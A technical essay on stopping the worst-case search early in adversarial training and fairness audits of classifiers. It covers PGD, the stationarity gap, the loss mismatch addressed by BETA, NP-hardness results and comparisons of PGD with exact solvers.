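# Stopping the inner maximisation early in adversarial training and auditing

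## The worst-case search inside robust training and auditing

Adversarial training aims to stop small, deliberate changes to an input from spoiling a machine-learning model's output. For each training example, a program searches nearby inputs for the one on which the model does worst, then adjusts the model to do better on it. Some audits of finished models run the same search without adjusting the model. In both uses, the search rarely runs to completion. Practitioners give it a fixed number of steps and use whatever input it has reached by then.

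Robust training and auditing search for worst-case inputs because a classifier can do well on ordinary inputs and fail on deliberately altered ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and it labelled 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a single gradient calculation per image to choose the changes, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

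The other classifier predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, from the records of 45,222 people in the Adult dataset. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, made two copies of each record that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife. A standard neural network classified the two copies differently in about 15% of the pairs.

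The person training the digit reader and the person auditing the income classifier both want to find where the model does worst near a given input, but they define "near" differently. The trainer considers barely visible changes to an image, while the auditor considers changes to a person's data in legally or morally irrelevant respects.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

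$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of examples, and E is the average over it. The change to the input is δ, and S contains every change the search may consider, so the inputs x + δ make up the perturbation set. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. In practice, a sum over the training examples replaces the average over D, as in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

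The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and searches for the δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then changes θ to lower the loss at that δ. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, independently of the others.

The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the highest loss in the perturbation set is low, the loss is low everywhere in the set, and no allowed change can fool the model. But the guarantee requires the true maximum. If a search returns some other point with low loss, the loss could still be high elsewhere in the set.

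### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation; applied to the negative of the loss, the method climbs. One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The search begins at a random point in the perturbation set. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. It discards the magnitudes because the set limits each pixel separately. If the loss were linear in each pixel and each pixel could move by at most α, the best move would be the full α for every pixel, however weak its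 individual effect. Finally, the projection Π returns the point to the perturbation set, which for images means clipping any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. The program takes K of these steps and then stops.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 (on the usual 0–255 pixel scale), α = 2 and K = 7. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of its range in four steps. If the random start places it at the edge opposite the one the gradient pushes it towards, it has 16 units to cross, and seven steps cover only 14 even if the gradient never changes sign.

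With K = 1, α = ε and no random start, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which returns x + ε·sgn(∇ₓL). This single step reduced the digit reader's accuracy to 6.4%. It finds the exact maximum when the loss is linear across the perturbation set. Adversarial training requires the least computation when it uses FGSM as its search, but it can then collapse in ways a later section covers.

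### Individual fairness and the fair metric

For the income classifier, pixel distance is no use. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should give similar outcomes to people who are similar with respect to the task, a principle now known as individual fairness. Later work usually writes it, for a model f, as

$$d_y\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\le L_{\text{fair}}\;d_x(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{for all }x_1,x_2$$

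The distance d_y measures how far apart two outputs are, d_x measures how far apart two people are, and the constant L_fair limits how large d_y can be relative to d_x. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which covers models that predict the time until an event, cites the same condition.

Nearly all the moral content is in d_x, the fair metric. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They also called justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Simply subtracting one person's record from another's is not an adequate metric. *Towards Fair Predictions* gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose records differ considerably but whose risk of stroke may be similar.

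Yurochkin and colleagues build a metric by choosing what it should ignore. They pick out "sensitive directions" in the data, meaning combinations of features that track gender or race, and measure distance only in what remains:

$$d_x^2(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^{\top}(I-P)(x_1-x_2)$$

where P projects onto the sensitive directions and I is the identity matrix. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, find these directions in the Adult data by fitting one classifier that predicts gender from the other features and another that predicts race. Two people who differ only along those directions are at distance zero. Yurochkin and colleagues call such people "comparable" and avoid "similar", because they may differ a good deal in respects the metric leaves out.

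### The penalised objective and where it comes from

Given a fair metric, the auditor takes a person's record xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ and searches for

$$\max_{x}\;\big\{\ell(f(x),y_i)-\lambda\,d_x^2(x,x_i)\big\}$$

where ℓ is again the loss. There is no boundary and so nothing to project onto. The search may go anywhere, but it pays λ times the squared fair distance for going there, and movement along a sensitive direction is free. The score compares the output at x with the correct label, whereas Dwork's inequality compares it with the output at xᵢ. An inaccurate model can therefore do badly here even if it is even-handed.

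The penalty has a derivation behind it. Suppose the auditor holds n records and may alter all of them, provided the average squared fair distance moved stays within a budget ρ. Labels must stay as they are. Which altered population gives the highest average loss? The least average cost of turning one distribution into another is the Wasserstein distance between them, written W, so the auditor is looking for the worst distribution P within Wasserstein distance ρ of the audit data Pₙ. That is a search over infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem of Blanchet and Murthy, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, brought into adversarial training, turns it into something manageable:

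$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_x\big(\ell(f(x),y_i)-\lambda d_x^2(x,x_i)\big)\Big\}$$

Half of the theorem has a short proof. An altered population within budget has a transport cost of at most ρ, so its average loss is at most λρ plus its average loss minus λ times its cost. That last difference cannot exceed what the auditor would get by choosing the best x for each record separately. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound for every λ, and the other half of the theorem is that the lowest of these bounds is exact. λ acts as a penalty on movement, and with the right λ each record can be moved independently, so one search over populations becomes n searches of the kind an attacker runs on a single image.

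The bound is guaranteed only if each of those n maxima is exact. A search that stops before reaching the maximum returns too small a value, and the sum may fall below the worst case it was meant to cap.

Sinha and colleagues fix λ instead of prescribing ρ, because for a smooth loss a large enough λ makes the expression in brackets concave, and gradient steps then converge quickly to its peak. Their argument requires a distance that grows in every direction. The fair metric above is flat along the sensitive directions, which interest the auditor most, so raising λ does not make the expression concave there. Maity and colleagues call the problem highly non-convex in general, and observe that auditors stop the search after a few iterations and so cannot guarantee an optimum. Their own test, which a later section describes, starts from an "unfair map" that sends each record to the point a stopped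 search reaches.

### Why the step budget is small and fixed

The simplest reason to stop early is to save computation. Ordinary training runs one forward pass per batch to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradients. Each inner step adds another forward and backward pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general formula as K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, where K is the number of inner steps. *SORA* (2026) lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD, so by that count training takes about eleven times as much computation.

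A more detailed count gives a somewhat lower figure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts arithmetic operations and finds that an adversarial iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An ordinary iteration takes about as much as 3 forward passes and an adversarial one about 27, of which the ten PGD steps account for 20. Sinha and colleagues report that training with 15 inner steps took five to ten times as long as usual. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) puts seven-step training of one CIFAR-10 network at about four days on a single graphics card, and proposes avoiding most of that computation by reusing the backward pass of the outer step.

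Extra processors are of limited help because the K steps have to run one after another. Each step needs the perturbation that the previous step produced, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also counts a forward and a backward pass for each inner step when estimating the compute needed for adversarial training of language models, and proposes reducing it by running the search on a pruned copy of the model. Multi-step PGD on every training example is still the default, according to *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025).

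K is kept small to limit computation, but using the same K for every example has more to do with hardware. Graphics processors work on a whole batch at once, and with a common K every example in the batch finishes together. If each search ran until it converged, the batch would not finish until its slowest search did. This could take much longer, since Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that the number of iterations needed varies from image to image.

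There is also no quick way to tell when a search has finished. Liang and colleagues criticise the usual attack methods for returning a point with no assessment of its quality. Their solver checks whether it has reached a stationary point, from which no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. On the loss-maximisation problem it can be about ten times slower than the standard attack, and they concede that it may not suit training. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the point has the highest loss.

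### Typical budgets

Evaluation budgets tend to be larger than training budgets, and the audit budget in the table below is larger still, mostly because of how often the search has to run. A trainer repeats it for every batch, on a model that keeps changing, while an auditor runs it once per record on a finished model. Maity and colleagues could run 500 steps of size 0.01 for each Adult record, with λ = 50. They audited a fifth of the data, about 9,000 people, which took some 4.5 million gradient calculations on small networks.

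Outside image robustness, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses a shorter search in training than in evaluation. Its training method searches for the settings that most damage a reconstruction of the model, taking three steps per batch. To save computation, each batch resumes the search where the previous one left off. The paper describes this as efficient "but not principled" because the search might get stuck in a local extremum, so evaluation restarts the search on every batch and takes more steps.

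| Work | Task | Steps in training | Steps in evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST digits, ε = 0.3 | 40 | up to 100, with up to 20 restarts |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 photographs, ε = 8 | 7 | 20 in the hardest attack |
| Sinha and colleagues | MNIST digits, penalised objective | 15 | 15 |
| Yurochkin and colleagues | Sentiment of words | 10 | – |
| Yurochkin and colleagues | Adult income | 40 | – |
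| Maity and colleagues | Adult income | – | 500 |
| Liang and colleagues, on the AutoAttack package's defaults | Image classifiers | – | 100, with five restarts |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | Reconstruction of a language model | 3 | more than 3 |

The step counts are not strictly comparable because step sizes and update rules differ. Yurochkin and colleagues, for instance, run a separate search within the sensitive directions before the 10 or 40 steps shown here.

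### Early termination is not early stopping

In machine learning, early stopping usually refers to the outer problem. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training data but raises it on the test data. Going back to an earlier checkpoint of one CIFAR-10 model cut its error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. This kind of stopping fixes θ once, at the end of a run, whereas stopping the inner search early fixes x at every batch, while θ is held constant. A training run can use either method without the other.

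The rest of the discussion covers only early termination, specifically how far the loss at the returned point falls below the true maximum and which conclusions about training, robustness and fairness still hold despite this gap.

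## Three reasons the returned point falls short of the maximum

Truncation occurs when the step budget runs out before the inner search reaches a stationary point. Trapping occurs when the search ends at a local peak or another stationary point where the loss is below the true maximum, which can happen even with unlimited steps. Mismatch is a separate problem that arises because the loss is only a proxy for the error that matters, so the model may classify even the highest-loss input correctly.

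Taking more steps reduces truncation but does not free a trapped search, which needs a new starting point. Neither remedy helps with mismatch, which needs a different objective.

Truncation and trapping add up. Write f_K for the loss at the returned point, f_∞ for the loss where the same search would settle if it kept going, and f* for the true maximum. Then

$$f^{*}-f_K=\underbrace{(f_\infty-f_K)}_{\text{truncation}}+\underbrace{(f^{*}-f_\infty)}_{\text{trapping}}$$

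The person running the search knows only f_K.

### A search in one dimension

In a one-dimensional example, the loss is f(x) = 0.2x + x² − 0.5x³, the original input is 0, and the perturbation set is the interval from −1 to 1, so ε = 1. The search starts at 0 and at each step moves by 0.25 times the slope, which is 0.2 + 2x − 1.5x².

The slope at 0 is only 0.2, so the first step goes to 0.05. The second reaches 0.124 and the third 0.230, where f is about 0.093. A search that stops there has barely left the original input. With more steps, it reaches the right-hand end of the interval on the eighth and stays there, with f = 0.7, but the maximum is 1.3, at the left-hand end.

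The total shortfall after three steps is therefore 1.3 − 0.093 = 1.207. Five more steps would recover the 0.607 due to truncation, but the remaining 0.6 is due to trapping and would persist however many steps were added.

The search goes the wrong way because it starts just to the right of a shallow dip in f at x ≈ −0.093. Starts to the right of the dip lead to x = 1, and starts to the left lead to the maximum at x = −1. A starting point chosen uniformly at random would fall to the left about 45% of the time, and five such starts, each run to the end, would all miss the maximum about 5% of the time. Random restarts would therefore help here, but for an image with thousands of pixel values, nobody can list the dips beforehand, so nobody knows how many restarts would be enough.

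PGD as described earlier uses only the sign of the slope. Three sign steps of 0.25 reach x = 0.75, where f is about 0.50, and truncation shrinks to about 0.2. A fourth step removes it. The trapping loss is still 0.6, because a step based on the sign of the slope moves in the same direction as one based on the slope itself.

### The stationarity gap

On a real network f_∞ and f* are both unknown, so the split above is not available. There is, however, a cheap test for whether a search has reached a stationary point. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, adapted it from a quantity used in constrained optimisation, the Frank–Wolfe gap. They call it the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For a returned point xᴷ it is

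$$c(x^{K})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\langle x-x^{K},\,g\rangle,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{K},y)$$

where 𝒳 is the perturbation set and the angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. In words, suppose the loss kept the slope it has at xᴷ across the whole set. The stationarity gap is the most that any allowed move would then gain.

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the maximum has a closed form. Let x⁰ be the original input and split the inner product in two:

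$$\langle x-x^{K},g\rangle=\langle x-x^{0},g\rangle-\langle x^{K}-x^{0},g\rangle$$

Only the first term depends on x. Pixel i can move at most ε from its original value, so the best it can contribute is ε|gᵢ|, by moving the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Adding over the pixels gives

$$c(x^{K})=\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^{K}-x^{0},g\rangle=\sum_i\big(\epsilon|g_i|-(x_i^{K}-x_i^{0})\,g_i\big)$$

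No term in the sum can be negative. A pixel's term is zero if the loss is flat in that pixel, or if the pixel is already at the limit of its range in the direction of the gradient. Computing the sum requires one gradient at xᴷ, which PGD would compute for its next step.

In the one-dimensional example, ε = 1 and the slope after three steps is 0.581, so the gap is 0.581 − 0.230 × 0.581 ≈ 0.447. The table shows how the gap changes during the search.

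| Step | x | Slope | f(x) | Stationarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.296 | 0.012 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.425 | 0.039 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.581 | 0.093 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.376 | 0.740 | 0.190 | 0.462 |
| 6 | 0.773 | 0.850 | 0.521 | 0.193 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| True maximiser | −1 | −3.300 | 1.300 | 0 |

The gap does not measure how much more loss can be gained. After three steps the gap is 0.447, while continuing to x = 1 would gain 0.607 and the true maximum is 1.207 higher. The gap also rises for the first four steps, even though f improves at each one, because the slope steepens faster than the remaining distance shrinks. Such a rise may be unusual in practice, since the gap fell consistently towards zero when Wang and colleagues ran PGD on 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 examples.

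At x = 1 the gap is zero. The slope there is still 0.7, but it points out of the interval, so no allowed move increases f to first order. The gap is also zero at x = −1, so we cannot use it alone to tell a loss of 0.7 from one of 1.3. It is even zero at the bottom of the dip, where f is lowest on the interval. A positive gap proves that the search stopped short of a stationary point, but the search can still have missed the maximum when the gap is zero. Wang and colleagues also use the gap to decide how hard to search at each stage of training, which a later section covers.

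### How far K steps can reach

Sometimes α, K and ε are enough to show that the search was truncated. A sign step moves each pixel by at most α, and projecting back onto the perturbation set never moves a pixel further from its starting value, so after K steps no pixel has moved by more than Kα. If the search starts at the original input and Kα is less than ε, it stays within a smaller box than the one in the objective and cannot reach the edge of the set, whatever the loss.

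With a random start, the requirement doubles to 2ε. The seven CIFAR-10 steps described earlier fall slightly short of this. Wang and colleagues note that twelve steps of ε/6 would be enough.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained income classifiers on the Adult data against changes to six numerical features, including age and weekly working hours, with a nominal limit of ε = 0.3 in standardised units. The training search began at the original record and took ten steps of 0.01, so no feature could move more than 0.10. The search could therefore reach only 1/729 of the volume of the nominal six-dimensional box. Rivas and Frank point this out and call the search "not evidence that the 0.3 inner maximum is solved".

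One of their two models was a logistic regression, which scores a record by a weighted sum of its features. For such a model the gradient's sign is the same everywhere, so a single step of 0.3 reaches the exact maximum. Ten steps of 0.01 stop a third of the way along the same line, so the entire shortfall here comes from truncation.

The short search was still useful for training. Rivas and Frank tested the finished models with a longer-reaching attack, whose ten steps of 2ε/10 could cross the full width of the box. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training, compared with ordinary training, raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) by 7.8 percentage points for the logistic regression and 11.5 for a small neural network. The inner search can therefore miss its stated maximum by a wide margin and still produce useful training examples, but the nominal radius does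 not describe what the model trained against.

### When the highest loss is not an error

Robust accuracy scores each input as right or wrong, so the error on a single input is either 0 or 1, and most small changes to the input do not change it. The gradient of this error is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. Practitioners therefore maximise a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

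Suppose two allowed changes to an image produce the following probabilities for three classes, of which the first is correct:

| | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.916 | correct |
| Change B | 0.48, 0.52, 0 | 0.734 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks change A and reports that the model held firm. Change B would have fooled it.

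Cross-entropy shows whether the model is right only when it is low or high enough. If it is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model is right. With C classes, if it is above ln C, the correct class has probability less than 1/C, so some other class has more and the model is wrong. Between those values, the model could be right or wrong. For three classes, this range runs from 0.693 to 1.099, and both changes above fall inside it. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it extends to 2.303. With two classes, the two thresholds are equal, so this mismatch cannot arise for the income classifiers.

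*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this example. As the number of classes grows, a barely correct prediction spread over all of them can have an arbitrarily high loss, while the loss for a narrow mistake between two classes stays near 0.693.

Robey and colleagues show that a real set of inputs can offer an attacker such a choice. Their example is a linear classifier that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives its three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in straight-line distance. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the loss is 0.970 and the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), which the attacker can also reach, the loss is only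 0.920, but the third class beats the first by 0.57 to 0.43. Maximising cross-entropy uses the whole distance to lower the correct score and leaves the other two tied, when using part of it to raise one of them would have caused a misclassification. This failure doesn't involve truncation or trapping, because the search has found the true maximum of cross-entropy, which is the wrong quantity to maximise here.

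The problem arises because cross-entropy, after rescaling, is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound helps the trainer because it limits how large the error can be, but an attacker who raises it is not guaranteed to increase the error. Robey and colleagues conclude that the trainer and the attacker should optimise different quantities, hence the "non-zero-sum game" in their title.

### Searching for the largest margin

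For the attacker, they propose the margin by which a wrong class j outscores the correct class y:

$$M_j(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x)$$

where f_j(x) is the model's raw score for class j, before it converts scores to probabilities. The attacker looks for the largest M_j over every wrong class and every allowed change. If that maximum is positive, the input that attains it is misclassified by definition. If it is negative, no wrong class overtakes the correct one anywhere in the perturbation set, and no successful attack exists. The argument works for any network. In the three-class example, the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the best margin is −0.288 for change A and 0.080 for change B. The attacker now picks the right one.

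The resulting algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. In training, the outer step then lowers cross-entropy at that point. On CIFAR-10, BETA needs nine searches per image, while PGD needs one.

BETA does well as an attack on finished models. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models and compared it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, run at the larger default budget given earlier. AutoAttack found slightly more errors on every model, but the robust accuracies differed by only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times as fast on average. One of AutoAttack's components, a targeted attack called APGD-T, also found slightly more errors than BETA on eight of the nine models when given the same 30 steps and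 single start. The comparison therefore supports aiming at wrong classes one at a time, but it does not show that BETA is better than existing attacks that do this.

The training results are more mixed. Robey and colleagues trained the same type of network with ten-step PGD and with ten-step BETA, and tested each at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | Under 40-step PGD, best / last | Under AutoPGD, best / last |
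|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% |

With BETA, robust accuracy hardly declined late in training, whereas with PGD it fell by 6.5 points under one attack and 1.7 under the other. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of loss causes robust overfitting, the late decline described in the previous section. But for anyone who keeps the best checkpoint, BETA gives no gain in robustness in this comparison and requires several times as many gradients. The gain in ordinary accuracy is a modest 1.7 points.

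BETA also removes only the mismatch. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum of each margin, but on a deep network each margin is as hard to maximise as cross-entropy. Truncation and trapping can still leave an attack of thirty gradient steps short of the maximum.

### NP-hardness

No efficient method can find the exact maximum for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The relevant theorems concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input within given linear limits whose output also meets given linear limits. A fast general method for this problem would give a fast method for thousands of others thought to have none. The inner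 maximisation is at least as hard, because anyone who could compute the highest score of a wrong class within the perturbation set could compare it with any threshold and so answer a question of this kind.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values of the three statements in a clause. One ReLU per clause then computes

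$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

This equals 1 if at least one statement holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the truth values solve the puzzle.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can satisfy every clause even when the puzzle has no solution. If every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, which is more than enough to count as satisfied. Katz and colleagues added further units to keep inputs near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in this part of the argument and in another, and repaired both. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, so the difficulty comes from the number of ways the units can switch on and off.

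A newer construction puts the result directly in terms of a maximum. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses four ReLUs per clause and obtains a network g for which

$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g(x)=\frac{m-u^{*}}{3}$$

where m is the number of clauses and u* is the smallest number that any choice of truth values leaves unsatisfied. The box [0,1]ⁿ is the perturbation set for ε = 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers g, so half-true answers no longer help: the all-grey input scores −m/6. Finding the worst-case input here means solving the puzzle as well as anyone can.

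Even approximating the answer is hard in general. Suppose a verifier reports a radius within which no attack exists, measuring the size of a change as the sum of the changes to all pixels. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that the smallest change that fools a network of n neurons is at most 0.99 ln n times the reported radius. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

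Their theorem is about distance, whereas the inner maximisation fixes the distance and looks for the highest loss. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to the inner maximisation. It proves that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also shows, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, that enumerating the regions on which the network is linear is close to the best possible general method.

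### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

All these results concern worst-case networks, such as those built to encode a logic puzzle. Image classifiers aren't trained to do that, and exact methods do succeed on some trained networks. The solver built by Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. It didn't have to try all 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

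Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handled much larger networks, with over 100,000 ReLUs. Within a small perturbation set, a large fraction of the units are always on or always off, so they behave linearly and only the rest need a yes-or-no variable. For one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a successful attack on 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the others.

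In a timing test on an MNIST classifier at the same ε, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and the median image required no branching between cases. When Tjeng and colleagues ignored the small size of the perturbation set while working out which units were fixed, the average rose to 58 seconds. The network in that test was trained by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the solver's speed may not carry over to networks trained with PGD. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifying networks of more than a few million neurons also remains a challenge.

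Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Soltanalian showed that the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among a network's weights. If a little random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. The proof uses puzzles in which either all clauses can hold together or every choice of truth values breaks at least a tenth of them. The difference between the network's maxima in these two cases therefore grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and sufficiently small noise almost never closes it.

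That means isolated coincidences cannot be the whole explanation, but an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. These theorems also do not give the size of the shortfall when PGD stops on an ordinary photograph, so it has to be measured.

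## How large the shortfall is and what it does to reported robustness

Finding one allowed change that makes a model misclassify an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed it. Reported robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack failed, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Hypothesis tests have the same asymmetry, which matters later for the fairness test.

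A shortfall in loss inflates reported robust accuracy only when the model classifies the returned point correctly and some other allowed point wrongly. With ten classes, any cross-entropy above 2.303 guarantees an error, so a search that stops at a loss of 3 has found a misclassified input even if the maximum is 10.

### Comparisons with exact solvers

Researchers can measure the shortfall directly only on networks small enough for an exact solver. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did so on an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their attack looked for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong digit, so its shortfall is the extra distance beyond the true minimum. Starting from the distance the attack found, they used the Reluplex solver to check for closer examples, halving the remaining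 range until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

The attack came on average within 11.6% of the smallest possible distance when distance was the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), and within 6.2% when it was the sum of the changes to all pixels (ℓ1). These averages cover only the cases that the solver finished. There were 90 cases for each network and distance measure, pairing each of ten images with nine wrong digits. Under ℓ∞, the solver finished 81 of the 90 for an adversarially trained network but only 38 for an ordinary one.

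Some misses were much larger than the averages. In many cases the closest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, and for the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network the improvement ranged from 21% to 47%. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradients that initially led away from the closest example. Moving the starting point slightly towards that example made the search converge to it, but random moves did not help much, so random restarts were a poor remedy.

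Carlini and colleagues took the averages as support for gradient attacks. But an error of a tenth in distance can noticeably change robust accuracy if many images have their closest adversarial example just inside ε.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on robust accuracy. The table below covers four MNIST networks, one for each value of ε, that share the same design with 4,804 ReLUs. For every test image, the exact solver determined whether an adversarial example existed within ε. The last column excludes images that the network misclassified before any attack.

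| ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

The error in robust accuracy is negligible at ε = 0.1 but almost ten percentage points at ε = 0.4. All four networks were trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so these figures may not apply to PGD-trained networks. At ε = 0.1, one PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs had an accuracy of 90.97% under PGD and 90.26% according to the solver.

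Tjeng and colleagues also examined which images PGD missed when it had a single random start. It was very successful when the closest adversarial example was much nearer than ε, and its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which gradient steps lead to an adversarial example. If this region fills a share p of the perturbation set, then R independent random starts all miss it with probability

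$$(1-p)^R$$

When the closest adversarial example is near, the set usually contains more of them, so p, the chance that a single start finds one, is larger. When p is 0.01, twenty starts all miss about 82% of the time. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside ε, so that it looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable.

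### The argument from concentrated losses

Mądry and colleagues had given a reason to expect small gaps. For several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set until the loss levelled off. The searches ended at many different places, about as far apart as random points in the set, but the final losses were very similar and included no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

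This is good evidence that more restarts of PGD would gain little on those images, but weaker evidence about the maxima that PGD did not find, because random starts cover very little of a space with hundreds of dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches a higher maximum only if it starts inside a box that covers 98% of each pixel's allowed range. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the box fills 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the perturbation set, or about one part in eight million. A hundred thousand random starts would all miss it about 99% of the time. Real regions of this kind are not boxes, but the example shows that a region can be wide in every direction and still be missed by a very large random sample.

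Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. The solvers later found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, at least on small networks. The conjecture could still be right about gradient methods, but an attacker can use other methods.

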